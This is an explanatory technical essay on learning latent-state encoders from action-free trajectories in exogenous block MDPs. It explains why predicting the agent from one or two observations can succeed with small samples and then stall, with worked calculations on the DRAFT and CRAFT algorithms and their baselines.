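# Shortcut features in representation learning from trajectories: why predicting the agent from one or two observations can work in small samples and then stall

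## What is learned from trajectories, and what counts as a shortcut?

In machine learning, representation learning turns raw data, such as camera images, into a compact description that other programs can use. When the data are recordings of agents acting in an environment, a good description captures what the agents can change by acting and leaves out the rest. One way to learn such a description is to train a program to guess which agent made a recording. However, the program can guess well even when the description it learns is useless for its intended purpose.

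Suppose two robots drive around the same office building for a month, each with a camera on its front. People walk through the picture, and the light changes during the day. The robots' owner has kept the videos but has no record of the motor commands. She wants to use the videos to prepare a third robot for jobs she has not yet chosen. For almost any job, this robot will need to tell from an image where it is and which way it is facing, but it will rarely need to know the colour of a visitor's coat. A useful program would therefore give the same code to all images from the same spot and angle, whoever is walking by, and different codes to images from different spots.

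Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, published recordings much like these. The dataset has 138 trajectories, 8.7 hours in all, of a legged Boston Dynamics Spot and a wheeled Clearpath Jackal that people steered around the University of Texas campus, indoors and outdoors, at busy hours. It also includes the joystick commands, so it matches the case here only if those are ignored. Learning without commands is useful because video is plentiful in areas such as gaming and software, while recordings that include the actions are scarce and expensive, as Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*.

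The main reason to leave things out is that tracking them can require many more codes. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent walking beside a pond in a park, with ducks and passers-by in view, and argues that some earlier methods would create a separate code for each combination of ducks and passers-by. If a building has 50 distinguishable robot positions and ten window blinds that other people raise and lower, a program that also tracks the blinds needs 50 × 2^10 = 51,200 codes instead of 50, and the third robot would have to learn what to do for each one.

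### The Ex-BMDP

A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of observations that the camera records over one agent's full run. The latent state, written s_h at step h, is the hidden part of the environment that the agent's actions control. For the robots, it is position and heading. An exogenous factor, written e_h, is a hidden part that changes over time whatever the agent does. A policy is the rule, often partly random, by which an agent picks its actions. An encoder is a function that maps each observation to one of a small set of codes and is meant to recover the latent state.

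Efroni and colleagues put these pieces together in a model that they call the exogenous block Markov decision process, or Ex-BMDP. Its defining property is that the probability of moving from one combination of state and exogenous factor to the next splits into two parts:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e)

Here a is the action and the primes mark the next step. In the building, this means the robot's commands do not move the passers-by and the passers-by do not move the robot.

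The main evidence on shortcuts in this setting comes from *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025), which uses a stricter version of the model. Every episode lasts H steps and starts in the same latent state. Latent state transitions are deterministic, s_{h+1} = T(s_h, a_h), so the same action in the same state at the same step always has the same result. The exogenous factors e_h form a Markov chain, so their next values depend, with some randomness, only on their present values. At each step the environment generates an observation x_h from s_h and e_h, and an ideal decoder could recover both from x_h without error. The word "block" in the model's name refers to this last assumption. The set of latent states is finite, but the exogenous factors may be continuous and very numerous.

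The learner has to find the decoder for s_h, which it can do only up to renaming because the videos do not determine which spot is number 1 and which is number 2. It does not need to find the decoder for e_h.

*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) drops one of these conditions, that the exogenous factor be readable from the observation. Its model therefore also covers an agent that can switch a "noisy TV" on and off while the noise continues even when the screen is off.

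The assumption about policies is harder to defend. In the 2025 paper, Levine and colleagues assume that the agents in the recordings choose their actions based on the latent state alone and ignore the exogenous factors. Misra and colleagues make the same assumption and justify it with the example of a game player, who is unlikely to turn left because some leaves are moving in the background. This argument is persuasive for background leaves but much less so for robots among people, one of the applications Levine and colleagues have in mind, because a well-behaved robot slows down for a pedestrian. Levine and colleagues suggest that a feature to which expert agents respond may be worth encoding anyway, since it probably bears on what those agents were trying to achieve, but the mathematics still depends on the assumption.

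### Why one agent's video is not enough

When the actions are recorded, the latent state can be recognised as the part of the image whose next value depends on the action. Misra and colleagues proved, using a small example, that without the actions there is in general no way to recognise it when the exogenous factors are correlated over time.

Each observation is a row of d bits, and each video has a single step from the first observation to the second. Fair coin tosses set the bits in the first observation. The agent controls one bit, bit i, and has two actions, 0 and 1. If the action equals the current value of bit i, the bit's next value is 1; otherwise it is 0. The agent in the videos picks action 0 with probability p, whatever it sees. If bit i is 0, it becomes 1 when the agent picks 0. If bit i is 1, it becomes 0 when the agent picks 0. The controlled bit therefore flips with probability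 p. The other d − 1 bits are exogenous, and Misra and colleagues let each of them flip independently with the same probability p. The videos then have exactly the same distribution whichever bit the agent controls, so no number of videos can reveal which one it is.

To be safe, an encoder could keep all d bits, but it would then need 2^d codes for a state that has two values. The theorem shows that not many fewer will do. For any ε between 0 and 1 and any encoder with at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) codes, there is an environment of this kind in which an agent that receives only the encoder's output ends up more than ε below the best achievable reward, however many videos the encoder was trained on and however long the agent practises afterwards. With ten bits, the proof sets ε at 1/40, so even with 512 codes there is some choice of the controlled bit for which the agent loses more than 0.025 out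 of a maximum reward of 1. The loss is modest, but the number of codes that fail to prevent it doubles with each added bit. Misra and colleagues also give a more visual example, a picture of N × N identical mazes with an agent in each, of which the learner will control just one. Without actions, nothing distinguishes that maze from the others, so an encoder has to memorise them all.

Misra and colleagues present this as a worst case. Training on video can succeed if the agent's own state influences what comes next more than anything else in the picture does. Their experiments support the claim that correlation over time matters. In a small grid world, they laid ten coloured diamonds over the image and trained an encoder to predict future frames. The encoder still supported a good policy when the diamonds jumped to random positions and colours at every step, but performance was much lower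 when they moved along predictable paths, and it fell further as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. A method with access to the action labels was far less affected.

### What a second agent adds

Adding a second agent that behaves differently makes it possible to tell which of the d bits is controlled. Let p be 1/3, and add an agent that picks action 0 with probability 2/3 in the same environment. Bit i now flips in a third of the first agent's videos and two thirds of the second's, while every other bit flips in a third of both agents' videos. Comparing the flip rates therefore identifies the controlled bit. A single frame can't identify it, because each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at both steps, whichever agent is acting.

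This calculation extends the example of Misra and colleagues with an idea that Levine and colleagues build on, that controllable features change differently under different agents while exogenous features change in the same way under all of them. Their algorithm for recovering the latent state, CRAFT, depends on this comparison. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) illustrates the idea with videos of a television whose channel sometimes changes. The viewer may be using a remote control or the set may be faulty, and one viewer's video is not enough to tell which. If the channel changes at different rates for different viewers, the viewers must be causing some of the changes. Schur proves a result similar in spirit to the hardness theorem, that hidden actions and their effects cannot in general be identified from a single demonstrator.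 He then shows that they can be identified from sufficiently diverse demonstrators, apart from the naming of the actions.

Both arguments rest on two assumptions. The first is that the agent's identity affects the next observation only through the action, so the comparison fails if one viewer owns a different model of television. The second is that the agents behave differently enough. If both robots behave alike in the lobby, we can't learn how the lobby works by comparing their videos. Levine and colleagues require a minimum difference between the two policies at every latent state, but acknowledge that this may be impractical.

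### Agent prediction and its two scores

The natural way to make the comparison with a learning program is agent prediction, which trains the program to guess which agent produced an observation or a pair of consecutive observations. Nobody has to label the videos by hand, because whoever collected them knows which robot each came from. The hope is that guessing well will require the program to pick out the features that the agents control.

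Karnan and colleagues tried this task on real data, though for another purpose. They trained a neural network to distinguish between two people who had steered the Spot robot along the same campus road, based on ten-second stretches of sensor data and joystick commands. With twelve trajectories for training and four for validation, the network reached an accuracy of 74.48%. They reasonably took this as evidence that there is more than one considerate way to drive a robot through a crowd. The accuracy does not show whether the network's internal features describe the robot's position, the driver's preferred speed or something else.

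Because of that gap, two scores are needed. Prediction accuracy is how often the program guesses the agent correctly. Encoder accuracy is how often the encoder's code matches the latent state, under the best naming of its codes. For a state with two values, encoder accuracy can't fall below 50%, which is chance, because an encoder that matches 30% of the time matches 70% once its two codes are swapped.

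Prediction accuracy and encoder accuracy can rank encoders in opposite orders. Suppose the latent state is which wing of the building a robot is in, east or west. Robot A spends three quarters of its time in the east wing and robot B one quarter, and the owner has equally many images from each. An encoder that identifies the wing perfectly has an encoder accuracy of 100%, but a prediction accuracy of only 75%, because the best available rule is to guess A for the east wing and B for the west. If robot A has a scratch on its lens, a second encoder that detects only the scratch has a prediction accuracy of 100%, so selecting by prediction accuracy would favour it over the first. Its encoder accuracy is 75%, only because the robots divide their time between the wings differently, and would drop to 50% if both spent equal time in each.

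The Ex-BMDP rules out scratches of this sort because its observations depend only on the latent state and the exogenous factors. The exogenous factors behave identically under both agents, so they cannot help to identify the agent by themselves. A misleading feature in an Ex-BMDP must therefore involve the latent state in a form that hides it, and the relevant form here is XOR.

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Staircase lights with one switch upstairs and another downstairs often work this way, so the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. If someone sets the downstairs switch by tossing a coin, a person who sees only the lamp can't tell anything about the position of the upstairs switch.

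Mutual information measures such clues by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y, it is the sum of P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] over all pairs of values, measured in bits. In the building, A-and-east and B-and-west each make up 37.5% of the images, the other two combinations make up 12.5% each, and P(x)P(y) is always 25%. The sum is about 0.19 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the robot with certainty. For the lamp and the upstairs switch, all four combinations have probability 25%, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

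### Two kinds of shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularise the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In their taxonomy, a shortcut passes a test on new data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. One of their examples is a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

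Later work still treats the change of conditions as central, although *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field lacks a unified formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a clean definition that splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but during deployment it carries none. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A visual cue that has positive mutual information with the task during training can replace the instruction, and tests that pair cues with the wrong tasks reveal this.

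An older use of "shortcut" is closer to agent prediction. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on one task, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated, in the hope that it will learn features that are useful for other tasks. A shortcut is an easy solution to the training task that lets the network succeed without learning those features. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the damage by adding to each training picture a small arrow that revealed the rotation. When the resulting features were used to recognise the objects in the pictures, accuracy was 17.8%, against 81.8% for features learned from pictures without the arrow.

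Agent prediction is a training task of this kind, and its shortcuts can do harm even when conditions don't change. In the staircase example, if the downstairs switch stays where it is for a whole evening, the lamp changes exactly when someone flicks the upstairs switch. If two residents differ in how often they flick it, an observer can learn to tell them apart from the lamp without learning whether the switch is up or down. Levine and colleagues built a feature of this type into a small artificial environment. They report that, over two consecutive steps, the feature is about as informative about the agent as the latent state is, but provides no information about the latent state itself.

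Such a distractor feature does not fit the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. In an Ex-BMDP with agents that ignore the exogenous factors, the latent states at the two steps already contain everything that the two observations can reveal about the agent, so the distractor never carries information that the core feature lacks, in training or afterwards. It would also pass the test that exposed the pneumonia program. Its prediction accuracy stays the same on new episodes from the same two agents, and also when the exogenous factors change, provided that the downstairs switch still stays fixed within each episode. The failure shows only in the encoder accuracy, which can't be computed without the true latent state, and that state is what the owner of the two robots hoped to get from her videos.

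## When does guessing the agent reveal the latent state?

If every run lasts only two steps, the encoder that best predicts the agent is also the true encoder, so the owner of the two robots can find it without seeing the latent state. Levine and colleagues start with this case and call their algorithm for it DRAFT, because it is a first draft of CRAFT.

### Why the best guesser is the true encoder

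Suppose both robots start every run in the lobby and then drive into the east or west wing. Robot A goes east in a fraction γ_A of its runs, and robot B in a smaller fraction γ_B. The owner has m videos from each robot. The first image of every video shows the lobby, with the same mix of passers-by and lighting for both robots. These images therefore don't help predict the agent, and DRAFT gives them all the same code.

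For the second images, DRAFT searches a fixed set of encoders, each of which gives an image the code 0 or 1. Code 0 counts as the guess "robot A" and code 1 as the guess "robot B". DRAFT keeps the encoder with the lowest loss, where

loss = (share of A's images with code 1) + (share of B's images with code 0)

With equally many videos from each robot, prediction accuracy is 1 minus half the loss.

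Let u be the share of east-wing images that an encoder codes as 0, and w the share of west-wing images that it codes as 1. These are its success rates on the two states. Wrong guesses then come from four places:

- A's east-wing images with code 1: γ_A(1 − u)
- A's west-wing images with code 1: (1 − γ_A)w
- B's east-wing images with code 0: γ_B u
- B's west-wing images with code 0: (1 − γ_B)(1 − w)

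Adding them up and collecting the terms in u and w gives the expected loss:

loss = 1 + (γ_A − γ_B) − (γ_A − γ_B)(u + w)

The robots' behavior determines everything except u + w. Because γ_A is larger than γ_B, the loss is lowest when u and w are both 1, which only the true encoder achieves.

The sum uses the same u and w for both robots, which is valid in an Ex-BMDP because east-wing images have the same distribution whichever robot recorded them. Every failure later in this section occurs because this property does not hold.

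If γ_A is 0.75 and γ_B is 0.5, the loss is 1.25 − 0.25(u + w). The table applies this formula to several encoders.

| Encoder | u | w | Expected loss | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True encoder | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 62.5% |
| Wrong 10% of the time in each wing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Detects only whether a blind is up, which it is in 70% of runs | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| The wing XOR a fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
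| True encoder with its codes swapped | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 37.5% |

An encoder can guess the agent no better than chance if it ignores the wing, or if its output mixes the wing with a coin toss that masks it, as the staircase lamp does. So the distractor features that cause trouble in longer episodes are harmless here.

However, the reward for being right is small. An encoder that is wrong 10% of the time has a loss only 0.05 higher than the true encoder's, or 2.5 percentage points of prediction accuracy. In general, a rise of δ in the loss means that the two failure rates together have risen by δ/(γ_A − γ_B), here 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. (The paper's text multiplies by the gap at this point instead of dividing, but its later sample requirement fits the division.)

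The score is also hard to interpret by itself. A prediction accuracy of 60% could come from an encoder with a 10% error rate and a gap of 0.25 between the robots' behavior, or from a perfect encoder and a gap of 0.2. DRAFT can rank encoders even when the gap is unknown, but the owner needs to know the gap to calculate the best encoder's accuracy from its score.

### The same result in other fields

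Particle physicists had already used this principle. A collision can produce a jet, a spray of particles that starts from either a quark or a gluon, and nobody can label real jets with certainty. But some types of collision produce more quark jets than others. *Classification without labels* (Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler, 2017) proved that the best classifier for telling apart the jet mixtures from two such types of collision is also the best for telling quark jets from gluon jets.

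Their proof covers classes that overlap, so that even the best classifier makes mistakes. Let R be how many times likelier an observation is under the first class than under the second. If the first class makes up a share f₁ of one mixture and f₂ of the other, the same ratio for the two mixtures is

(f₁R + 1 − f₁) / (f₂R + 1 − f₂)

This ratio increases with R whenever f₁ is larger than f₂, so it ranks the observations in the same order as R. Metodiev and colleagues trained a network on 150,000 simulated jets from two mixtures, one with 80% quark jets and the other with 20%, and it performed about as well as a network trained on pure samples.

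When classes overlap, one still has to choose a threshold in that order, and they recommend using a small sample with known class shares to do so. DRAFT avoids this problem because the wings do not overlap. An east-wing image is γ_A/γ_B = 1.5 times as likely to come from A as from B, and a west-wing image is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as likely. One ratio is always above 1 and the other below it, so guessing the likelier robot separates the wings.

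A program that outputs probabilities instead of just guesses can even recover the robots' behaviour. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extends the principle to more than two classes and shows how to compute the hidden class shares from the classifier's output, provided that every class has some examples that could belong to no other. In the building, the ideal output is a 60% probability of robot A for every east-wing image and 33.3% for every west-wing image. With equally many videos from each robot, those probabilities can only arise if 75% of robot A's images and 50% of the other robot's come from the east wing.

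Their guarantee requires at least as many mixtures as classes, and extra mixtures help. When they sorted photographs into ten classes, accuracy rose from 55% with ten mixtures to about 65% with 30 or 50.

### How many videos DRAFT needs

The derivation concerns expected loss, but DRAFT can only measure loss on the videos it has. Some encoder may overfit, matching chance patterns in those videos better than the true encoder does. With 24 videos from each robot, an encoder that assigns codes by coin toss has about a 3% chance of a lower measured loss than the true encoder. Among 100 such encoders, about three should beat it.

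Levine and colleagues control this by assuming that the set of encoders is finite and not too large. The measured loss then differs from the expected loss by an amount of order 1/√m. They conclude that an encoder error of at most ε requires a number of videos of order

m ≈ 1 / ((γ_A − γ_B)² ε²)

They leave out the constants, which we can get from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value. For N encoders, there is a 95% chance that every measured loss lies within √(ln(40N)/m) of its expected value. An encoder whose error averages ε over the two wings has an expected loss 2(γ_A − γ_B)ε above the minimum, so it can have the lowest measured loss only if sampling error makes up that difference. This rules out errors above ε once m reaches ln(40N)/((γ_A − γ_B)² ε²).

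For 100 encoders, a gap of 0.25 and an error of 10%, the formula gives about 13,300 videos from each robot. The number of encoders affects this figure far less than the gap does. A million encoders would need only about 28,000 videos per robot, while halving the gap to 0.125 with the original 100 encoders quadruples the requirement to about 53,000, because the signal is half as large relative to the same sampling noise.

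These figures are pessimistic because an encoder that is wrong on 10% of images agrees with the true encoder on the other 90%, so luck can affect the comparison only on the images where they differ. With 100 such encoders and 1,000 videos from each robot, a direct calculation gives about a 1% chance that any of the encoders beats the true one. By this calculation, the number of videos needed grows roughly as 1/ε rather than 1/ε², but it still depends on the gap.

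Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, studied the same two-mixture problem for classifiers in general, and their results support this dependence on the gap. They proved that a classifier's error can be estimated without bias from two unlabelled sets with different, known class shares, but not from a single set. The single-set result resembles the hardness result for a single agent. Their bound on the extra error grows as the inverse of the difference between the shares, and squaring it gives the same requirement as DRAFT's.

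In experiments on images of handwritten digits divided into two classes, the error rose modestly as the shares became more even, from 2.31% with shares of 90% and 10% to 3.01% with 80% and 20%, and 4.24% with 70% and 30%.

### Why repeating DRAFT is risky

Real episodes last longer than two steps, so the obvious extension is to run DRAFT again at each step. The owner would first use the encoder to sort the videos into east and west groups. All robots in the east group should then be in the same state, as they were in the lobby, so she could run DRAFT on their next images to separate the two places they can reach from the east wing. She would do the same for the west group.

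Some places can be reached from both wings. She would find them by training a classifier to distinguish the new groups and merging any two that it can't separate better than chance.

The problem starts with the videos that the first encoder sorted wrongly. Levine and colleagues estimate that the number of these videos is on the order of √m/(γ_A − γ_B). With 10,000 videos from each robot and a gap of 0.25, this is 400, or 4%, again ignoring constants. More data reduces this share, but the errors may not be a random sample, because the encoder may rely partly on exogenous factors, which persist to the next step.

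For example, suppose the blinds are down in 10% of runs and stay down throughout. DRAFT has picked an encoder that identifies the wing correctly when the blinds are up and wrongly when they are down. The encoder puts 67.5% of A's videos in the east group correctly and 2.5% wrongly, so the blinds are down in 3.6% of A's videos in that group. For B the figures are 45% and 5%, so the blinds are down in 10% of B's videos there. The robots don't affect the blinds, but within this group the blinds help distinguish the robots.

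This breaks the property that made DRAFT work, that images of one state look alike whichever robot recorded them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also assume this property and warn that without it the recovered classes may reflect peculiarities of the individual mixtures. Metodiev and colleagues raise a similar concern about physics data, because quark jets from different types of collision are not quite the same. They avoided the issue in their own test by mixing the samples artificially.

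### How a small error can grow

DRAFT is also sensitive to small amounts of skewed data. Levine and colleagues show this with a constructed example in which a share ε_bad of each robot's images is unusual. In the building example, we could replace 1% of A's images with west-wing images taken during a fire drill, and 1% of B's with east-wing images taken during a power cut. Both kinds of image are otherwise negligibly rare. The true encoder still identifies the wing in all these images.

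An ordinary image gives only a weak clue to the robot, whereas a fire-drill image gives A away completely. An encoder can therefore lower its loss by coding the fire-drill images as "east", the code that stands for A, and the power-cut images as "west". This saves 2ε_bad. On ordinary images, an average error of x costs 2(γ_A − γ_B + ε_bad)x. The saving and the cost cancel when

x = ε_bad / (γ_A − γ_B + ε_bad)

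An encoder with this error rate on ordinary images has the same expected loss as the true encoder, so DRAFT might return either. (The paper's losses for these two encoders omit a factor of two, which does not affect the result.) If 1% of images are unusual, the error can reach 0.01/0.26 = 3.8% with a gap of 0.25, and 16.7% with a gap of 0.05.

If each run of DRAFT passed its errors to the next in this worst possible form, with the gap staying at 0.25, an error of 1% would become 3.8%, then 13.3%, then 34.8%. If the error started at 0.01%, it would pass 25% on the sixth run instead of the third. Each run multiplies small errors by almost four, so ten more steps would require an initial error about a million times smaller. Since a smaller error requires more videos, the number of videos needed would grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

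This is an obstacle to a proof, but it does not show that repeated DRAFT must fail. Levine and colleagues say they do not claim that it needs exponentially many samples, only that it is hard to prove otherwise. Their example covers a single step, with errors arranged to do the most damage, and it requires the misleading encoder to be in the set that DRAFT searches. They do not show that DRAFT's own errors would repeatedly take this form. I expect errors to do less damage in many ordinary environments, but a guarantee must also cover the worst cases.

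The difficulty is specific to old videos without action labels. The algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, which can act in the environment, also trains a classifier to guess an observation's source, but the source is an action sequence instead of an agent. The algorithm keeps one action sequence for each state it can reach, extends each sequence by every possible action, and runs these longer sequences to collect new observations. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they lead to the same state and the algorithm drops one. Because it collects a fresh dataset at every step, it never has to sort old data with an imperfect encoder.

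Recorded actions would help in a similar way. Levine and colleagues note that someone who knows the deterministic dynamics up to a given step can use the actions alone to work out which state each trajectory has reached. The owner of the two robots has neither option, so CRAFT uses the complete, unsorted recordings to train a separate predictor for each step.

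## What did the test on longer episodes find, and why does a single observation fail?

Levine and colleagues tested CRAFT on episodes of 30 steps, in an artificial environment simple enough to calculate the accuracy of every possible encoder exactly. They compared it with two simpler methods, one that predicts the agent from single observations and one that uses pairs of consecutive observations. With more data, CRAFT became almost perfect, the single-observation method hardly improved, and the pair method got worse.

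### The environment

The latent state is 0 or 1, and every episode starts in state 0. The agent chooses action 0 or 1 at each step, and that action becomes the next state. Agent A chooses each action with probability 1/2. Agent B stays in the current state with probability 3/4 and switches with probability 1/4. If the two states were the wings of the building, robot A would pick a wing at random each time, while robot B would usually stay where it was.

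Each observation is a row of 128 bits. One of them is the latent state itself. Each of the other 127 is a disguised copy, the state XOR an exogenous bit of its own, which shows the state when the exogenous bit is 0 and the opposite when it is 1. (The paper's formula numbers the copies up to H − 1, which would be 29. It must mean M − 1, where M is the 128 bits of the observation, and the version that Levine and colleagues published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* has the same slip.)

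Of the exogenous bits, 126 are two-state Markov chains. Each chain has its own probabilities of starting at 1, switching from 0 to 1 and switching from 1 to 0, which Levine and colleagues draw uniformly at random. The remaining exogenous bit is set by a fair coin toss at the start of each episode and keeps its value to the end. The copy made with this bit is the constant-mask distractor. It behaves like the staircase lamp on an evening when nobody touches the downstairs switch.

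An encoder in this test picks one of the 128 bits and ignores the rest. The learner needs a separate encoder for each step because the environment shuffles the bits differently at each step. The order at a given step is the same in all episodes, so the state might always be bit 17 at step 5 and bit 90 at step 6.

The shuffle makes the task much harder. Without it, a method could locate the state at step 2, where it is easiest to find, and use the same position for the rest of the episode. A real camera does not rearrange its pixels between frames, so the test is harder than ordinary video in this respect. But the theory allows a different encoder at every step, and the shuffle forces every method to handle that case.

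Levine and colleagues also used one-bit encoders and two-state chains in tests for their 2024 paper. In one test, the observation had 512 bits, of which between 20 and 40 marked the latent states and the rest were chains. The chains stood alone, without XOR, and the algorithm could choose its own actions. Such chains carry no information about the agent, but in the 2025 environment XOR mixes the latent state into every bit, so most of the wrong bits also carry some information about the agent.

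### How the encoders were scored

Since the naming of an encoder's codes does not matter, Levine and colleagues define the encoder accuracy of a copy as

max(P(exogenous bit = 0), P(exogenous bit = 1))

If a copy's exogenous bit equals 1 in 20% of episodes at some step, the copy's encoder accuracy at that step is 80%. The state scores 100%, and the constant-mask distractor scores 50%. These probabilities follow from the parameters of each chain, so Levine and colleagues calculated them instead of estimating them from test episodes. They then averaged the scores over the steps.

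Both baselines choose bits by their mutual information with the agent's identity, measured on the collected trajectories. The single-observation method takes the bit with the highest mutual information at each step. The paired-observation method considers all 128 × 128 = 16,384 combinations of one bit from a step and one bit from the next, and takes the combination whose two bits together have the highest mutual information with the agent's identity. Most steps belong to two pairs, one with the step before and one with the step after, so this method can return two encoders for the same step. Levine and colleagues averaged the two encoders' accuracies.

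They ran each method with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trajectories from each agent. The table gives the average encoder accuracy over 20 runs, each with a different random seed.

| Method | 500 per agent | 1,000 per agent | 5,000 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 86.4% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Single observation | 67.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Paired observations | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

With 500 trajectories per agent, the paired method is one point ahead of CRAFT. The paper gives no error bars, so a difference this small could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for CRAFT's lead of almost 18 points over the paired method at 5,000 trajectories, or for its lead of about 30 points over the single-observation method.

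Unlike the baselines, CRAFT needs lower bounds on how much the agents' behaviour differs, how often each transition between states occurs, and how evenly the two agents contribute to each transition. Levine and colleagues gave it the exact values for this environment (ln 3, 5/32 and 1/5). The owner of the two robots would have to guess these bounds. Levine and colleagues also designed the test so that the two baselines would fail. It shows that the failures are possible and that CRAFT can avoid them, but it can't show how common they are.

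### Why the agents become indistinguishable

The argument for DRAFT in two-step episodes applies to any step at which the state has two values and the agents visit them at different rates. The single-observation method fails in longer episodes because, in this environment, those rates soon become almost equal.

Let p_h be the probability that agent B is in state 0 at step h. B can be in state 0 at the next step by staying there, with probability 3/4, or by switching from state 1, with probability 1/4:

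p_{h+1} = (3/4)p_h + (1/4)(1 − p_h) = 1/4 + p_h/2

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows that the distance between p_h and 1/2 halves at every step. Since p_1 = 1, the distance starts at 1/2, which gives

p_h = 1/2 + 2^(−h)

From step 2 on, agent A is in state 0 exactly half the time. The gap between the two agents' probabilities of being in state 0 at step h is therefore 2^(−h), as Levine and colleagues also state. At step 2, B is in state 0 in 75% of episodes and A in 50%, the same proportions as in the example of the two wings, so the best possible prediction accuracy is again 62.5%. By step 10, the gap is about 0.1 percentage points and the best possible accuracy is 50.05%.

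The latent state remains the best single predictor of the agent at every step after the first. A copy with an encoder accuracy of c has an expected gap of (2c − 1) × 2^(−h), so an 80% copy keeps 60% of the state's gap, and the constant-mask distractor has no gap. With unlimited data, the single-observation method would find the latent state every time.

### How much data each step costs

With limited data, the gap is detectable only if it is large relative to sampling noise. For a bit that is 0 half the time, the observed share of zeros in m trajectories has a standard deviation of √(0.25/m). The difference between the two agents' shares has a standard deviation of √(0.5/m), which is 3.2 percentage points for 500 trajectories per agent and 1 point for 5,000.

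The noise is as small as the gap when m reaches 2^(2h−1), as the next table shows for several steps.

| Step | Gap between the agents | Trajectories per agent for noise equal to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 points | 8 |
| 3 | 12.5 points | 32 |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 512 |
| 7 | 0.78 points | 8,192 |
| 10 | 0.098 points | about 524,000 |
| 20 | about 0.0001 points | about 550 billion |
| 30 | about 0.0000001 points | about 6 × 10^17 |

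Each further step halves the gap and so needs four times as many trajectories. Going from 500 to 5,000 trajectories gains only log₄(10) ≈ 1.7 steps out of 30.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the state is compared with 127 other bits, and any one of them could look more predictive by chance. If their noise were independent, the largest chance difference would typically be almost three standard deviations, or about 9 points with 500 trajectories and 3 points with 5,000. The state's gap is larger than that only up to step 3 with 500 trajectories and up to step 5 with 5,000. After that, some other bit will usually appear to be the better predictor.

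Mutual information does not help, because for bits close to 50–50 it is roughly 0.72 times the square of the gap. At step 10, the state has about 0.0000007 bits of mutual information with the agent. With 500 trajectories per agent, the strongest rival would, by chance, appear to have around 0.006 bits, several thousand times as much.

The single-observation method fails here because agent B has no lasting preference for either state. It only switches less often than agent A, and a switch isn't visible in a single observation. If agent B instead picked action 0 with probability 3/4 whatever the current state, it would be in state 0 in 75% of episodes at every step after the first, and the gap would stay at 25 points. With 500 trajectories per agent, that gap is almost eight standard deviations, so the method should choose the state or a close copy of it all the way to step 30. The television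 viewers Schur describes could differ in the same way as the actual agents, by watching each channel equally often but changing channels at different rates.

### Why the score settles near 69%

Even if the method is choosing mostly by luck, its encoder accuracy should be above 50%, because most copies agree with the state more often than chance. We can use the paper's parameters to calculate how far above.

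Take a chain that switches from 0 to 1 with probability a and from 1 to 0 with probability b. In the long run, it must switch equally often in both directions, so it spends a share a/(a + b) of its time at 1 and b/(a + b) at 0. The encoder accuracy of the matching copy is the larger of these two shares. Writing r for the smaller switching probability divided by the larger one, this is

encoder accuracy = 1/(1 + r)

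For instance, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, r is 0.25 and the encoder accuracy is 80%.

Both probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1. Whatever the larger one is, the smaller one is equally likely to be anywhere below it, so r is also uniform between 0 and 1. The expected encoder accuracy of a randomly picked copy is therefore the average of 1/(1 + r) over that range:

∫₀¹ dr/(1 + r) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

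The random starting probabilities matter only at the beginning. They raise expected accuracy to 75% at step 1, but it falls to 69.9% by step 2.

A score of 69.7% with 5,000 trajectories is thus about what picking bits at random would give. Accuracy should also vary widely around the average. By the same formula, about 14 of the 126 copies should have an encoder accuracy above 90%, and about 42 below 60%. Levine and colleagues note that a copy whose exogenous bit rarely changes the outcome is an imperfect but useful encoder.

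The close match between ln 2 and the table is partly a coincidence, because the method's picks are not entirely random. At the first few steps, it finds the state or a close copy. If all its other picks were uniformly random, the average would be about 71% with 500 trajectories and 73% with 5,000, which is higher than the table shows.

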